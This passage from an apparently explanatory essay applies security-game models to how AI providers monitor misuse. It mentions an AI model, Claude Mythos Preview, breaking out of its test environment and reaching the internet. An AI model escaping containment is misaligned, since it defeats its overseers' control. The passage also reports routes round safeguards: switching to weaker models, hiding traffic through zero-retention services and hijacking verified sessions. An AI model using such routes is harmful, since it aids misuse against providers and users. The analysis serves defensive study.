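Some of the attackers in these reports made surprising mistakes. The Russian operators of an influence campaign in Latin America used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). Local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, produced much of the campaign's published material (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI might have seen little of the operation if the operators had written their reports themselves.

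Game theorists often model mistakes with quantal response, in which a player usually picks the better option but sometimes a worse one. The probability of choosing an option worth *u* is proportional to

*e*^(λ*u*),

where λ measures how precisely the player chooses. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. The Coast Guard's PROTECT program uses a model of this kind.

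Mistakes matter most when the provider's plan depends on the attacker calculating precisely. In the earlier example with two doors, where an attack through the chat app gave the provider a loss of 5, the provider did best by announcing that it would watch the API 74% of the time. The API was then worth only 0.04 more to the attacker than the chat app, but a perfectly rational attacker still chose it. The table shows the provider's average loss if the attacker is less precise.

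| Attacker | API watched 74% of the time | 62% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better door | 0.78 | 1.14 | 1.50 |
| λ = 5 | 2.09 | 1.28 | 1.51 |
| λ = 1 | 2.21 | 1.87 | 1.77 |

Against an imprecise attacker, the "best" announcement leaves the provider worse off than making no announcement, which results in a loss of 1.875. Watching the API 62% of the time instead of 74% increases the provider's loss by 0.36 against a perfect attacker, but reduces it by about 0.8 at λ = 5 and 0.34 at λ = 1.

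James Pita and colleagues reached similar advice in a different way in *Robust Solutions to Stackelberg Games* (2010). In one of their methods, the defender assumes that the attacker may pick any option within some margin of its best one, and prepares for whichever of these would hurt the defender most. With a margin of 0.5, the provider in the example should watch the API just under 62.5% of the time. Their methods outperformed standard ones in experiments with human players.

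Pita and colleagues also allowed for people who have seen little of the defence and so assume it covers everything about equally. Suppose the attacker's estimate lies halfway between 50% and the true figure. The attacker would then choose the API even if the provider watched it almost every day. But if the attacker learned the true figure, it would switch to the chat app, and the provider would lose nearly 5 each time.

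In *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (2012), Bo An and colleagues studied attackers who watch a defence for a limited time, update their beliefs and then choose their best option. In their experiments, the defender did significantly better when it accounted for the limited surveillance. But more surveillance by the attacker isn't always worse for the defender. If the provider watches the API 74% of the time, an attacker needs to know that the figure is below 75%. After 100 days of observation, the attacker would still get this wrong about 37% of the time and choose the chat app. The provider would lose about 1.87 on average, which eliminates the gain from announcing.

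Quantal response assumes that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. The operators appear to have routinely described their covert operation to the company that polices it, which was a very serious mistake. They probably never considered it as a choice. The model is better suited to an attacker who is choosing between known options than to one who has overlooked the monitor. Some attackers also automate their planning, as the company with 12,000 test requests did, and a provider shouldn't count on them to make mistakes.

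### Attackers whose aims are unknown

In a Bayesian game, each player has a type, which determines its aims and abilities. The defender knows how common each type is but not which one it faces. The program for Los Angeles airport solves such a game.

In the earlier example with one review team, the best plan gave malware 56% of review time, fraud 33% and spam 11%. Every attacker could choose any of the three. Now suppose some attackers can only send spam. If they make up less than 44% of attackers, the original plan is still best. Above 44%, the best plan changes abruptly to 67% for spam, 33% for malware and none for fraud.

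The provider would probably misjudge which side of the threshold it was on. Suppose half of the attackers can only send spam and the other half use malware. Under the original plan, the team catches 11% of the spammers and 56% of the malware users, so spammers make up only 17% of those it catches. A provider that took 17% as the true share would see no reason to change its plan.

An attacker's skill used to give some clue to their identity, but Anthropic no longer considers skill a reliable indicator. With Claude's help, a lone political activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator all ran campaigns that hit many victims and would have required a skilled team a year earlier.

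Intent can be harder still to establish. Anthropic investigated scientists who used Claude to redesign toxins or to plan experiments with bird flu, and it does not claim that they meant harm. The same work could lead to medicines or weapons. Bayesian games usually assume that players know their own type, but this assumption can fail. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed that their work was basic or defensive science.

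### Attackers who go elsewhere

An attacker who faces a strict monitor can try another company's model. Zhipu wanted to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, but the model's safeguards hindered this. Zhipu employees switched to an older Claude model and to another US company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the attackers it stops increasingly appear to use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used several.

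The inspection game changes if the attacker has an alternative. In the earlier example, the attacker gained 5 from misuse if the provider didn't inspect the session and lost 20 if it did, so inspecting 20% of sessions deterred it. If the attacker can get help worth 3 from another model, it switches to that model once the provider inspects more than 8% of sessions. The provider then sees very little misuse, but most of the harm may still happen through the other model.

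If the attacker's alternative is a second monitored service, each company gains by inspecting slightly more than the other. Inspection rates could rise until both reach 20% and the attacker gives up. Jian Lou and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik found in *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi-Defender Security Games* (2015) that separate defenders often protect their targets more than they would if they cooperated. But AI companies also compete for honest customers, who may leave a service that interrupts them, and this pushes inspection rates down.

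No provider inspects an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer. If such a model is worth 3 to the attacker and the provider's model is worth 5, the provider can deny the attacker only the difference of 2.

Displacement can still do some good. Anthropic's classifiers restricted the bird flu researcher to two of its weaker models, which helped mostly with clerical tasks, data analysis and study design. Anthropic estimates that its stronger models would have helped substantially more.

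### Ordinary users

Most of the games have two players and represent honest users only through a cap on false positives or a loss to the provider. Real users also bear losses that the provider doesn't. Suppose that, in every million conversations, a stricter threshold would stop one more attack and interrupt 5,000 more honest users. If each interruption causes a loss of 1 to the provider and 5 to the user, the total loss is 30,000, of which the provider bears 5,000.

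A game that minimises the provider's losses can recommend too much monitoring or too little. If the attack would cost the provider 20,000 and nobody else anything, the provider will tighten the threshold even though this does more harm than good. If the attack would cost other people 100,000 and the provider only 3,000, the provider will leave the threshold alone even though tightening it would be worthwhile.

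*One Size Does Not Fit All* (2016), a game-theoretic study of airport screening, models ordinary passengers as well as an attacker. Passengers differ in their assessed risk and their flight, and all need screening before departure. The attacker hides among them and chooses a flight and a method of attack. The model accounts for the screening capacity that innocent passengers use, but an AI provider would also have to consider its innocent users' privacy.

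Stateful monitors need stored conversations, which services with zero data retention don't keep. Customers with confidential records have good reasons to want such a service, but the platform for life scientists used one to hide its traffic. Anthropic now argues that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires retaining at least some data.

Monitoring can also expose people who never chose the provider. In requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude, Anthropic found an engineer's internal code and working passwords for several Chinese companies. The engineer could not have known that Anthropic would receive them.

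Attackers can harm ordinary users more directly by stealing their API keys, the codes that identify paying customers. One activist ran a month-long hacking campaign on stolen keys and blended in with the owners' traffic. The owner of a stolen key gets the bill and the suspicion. If the provider blocks the key, the attacker only has to find another, so blocking mostly punishes the owner.

### Identity checks, vetted access and withheld models

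Providers can also change the game before an attacker sends a request. Anthropic requires the holders of some suspicious accounts to verify their identity and bans those who don't. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it had found to be the most common routes for fraud.

Identity checks raise the price of a replacement account, but criminals are already working on ways around them. One group that Anthropic investigated had automated the verification steps on financial exchanges and online marketplaces. It also lured victims to fake verification pages that passed their details to the genuine service. Once a victim had completed the real identity check, the group took over the verified session.

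Vetted access reserves sensitive capabilities for people the provider has approved. Anthropic considers this the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities, since a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent. Vetting also makes decomposition easier to stop. In the earlier three-part task, blocking the rarest part meant refusing 10 honest requests. If 9 of those came from vetted users, the provider could block that part for everyone else and refuse only one honest request.

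The attacker then has a reason to get into the vetted group. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, including attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days. All of these attempts failed. A provider also has to consider approved users who later cause harm, because vetting can confirm where a scientist works but not how the employer will use the results. Most Biopreparat researchers could honestly have described their work as defensive. Strict vetting would also exclude capable people who don't belong to a recognised institution.

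A provider can go further by withholding a model from the public, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which had broken out of its test environment and reached the internet. Technology and security firms got limited access first, through Project Glasswing, so that they could prepare before similar abilities spread (Bau, 2026). By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, neither of which was open to the public.

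In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause is narrower than a halt to development, which Amodei calls infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

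The games in earlier sections begin after the provider has released its model, so they leave out the choice of when to release it. Suppose a new model would bring honest users benefits worth 60 a month and enable misuse that does harm worth 100 a month. A better classifier, ready in two months, would cut the harm to 20 a month. Releasing the model now would cause a net loss of 80 before the classifier is ready, so it is better to wait. But if a competitor already offers attackers an equally useful model with no better safeguards, waiting may prevent little of the harm, and honest users still lose whatever benefits the new model would have added.

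Withholding a model also leaves the risk from people who already have access to it. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
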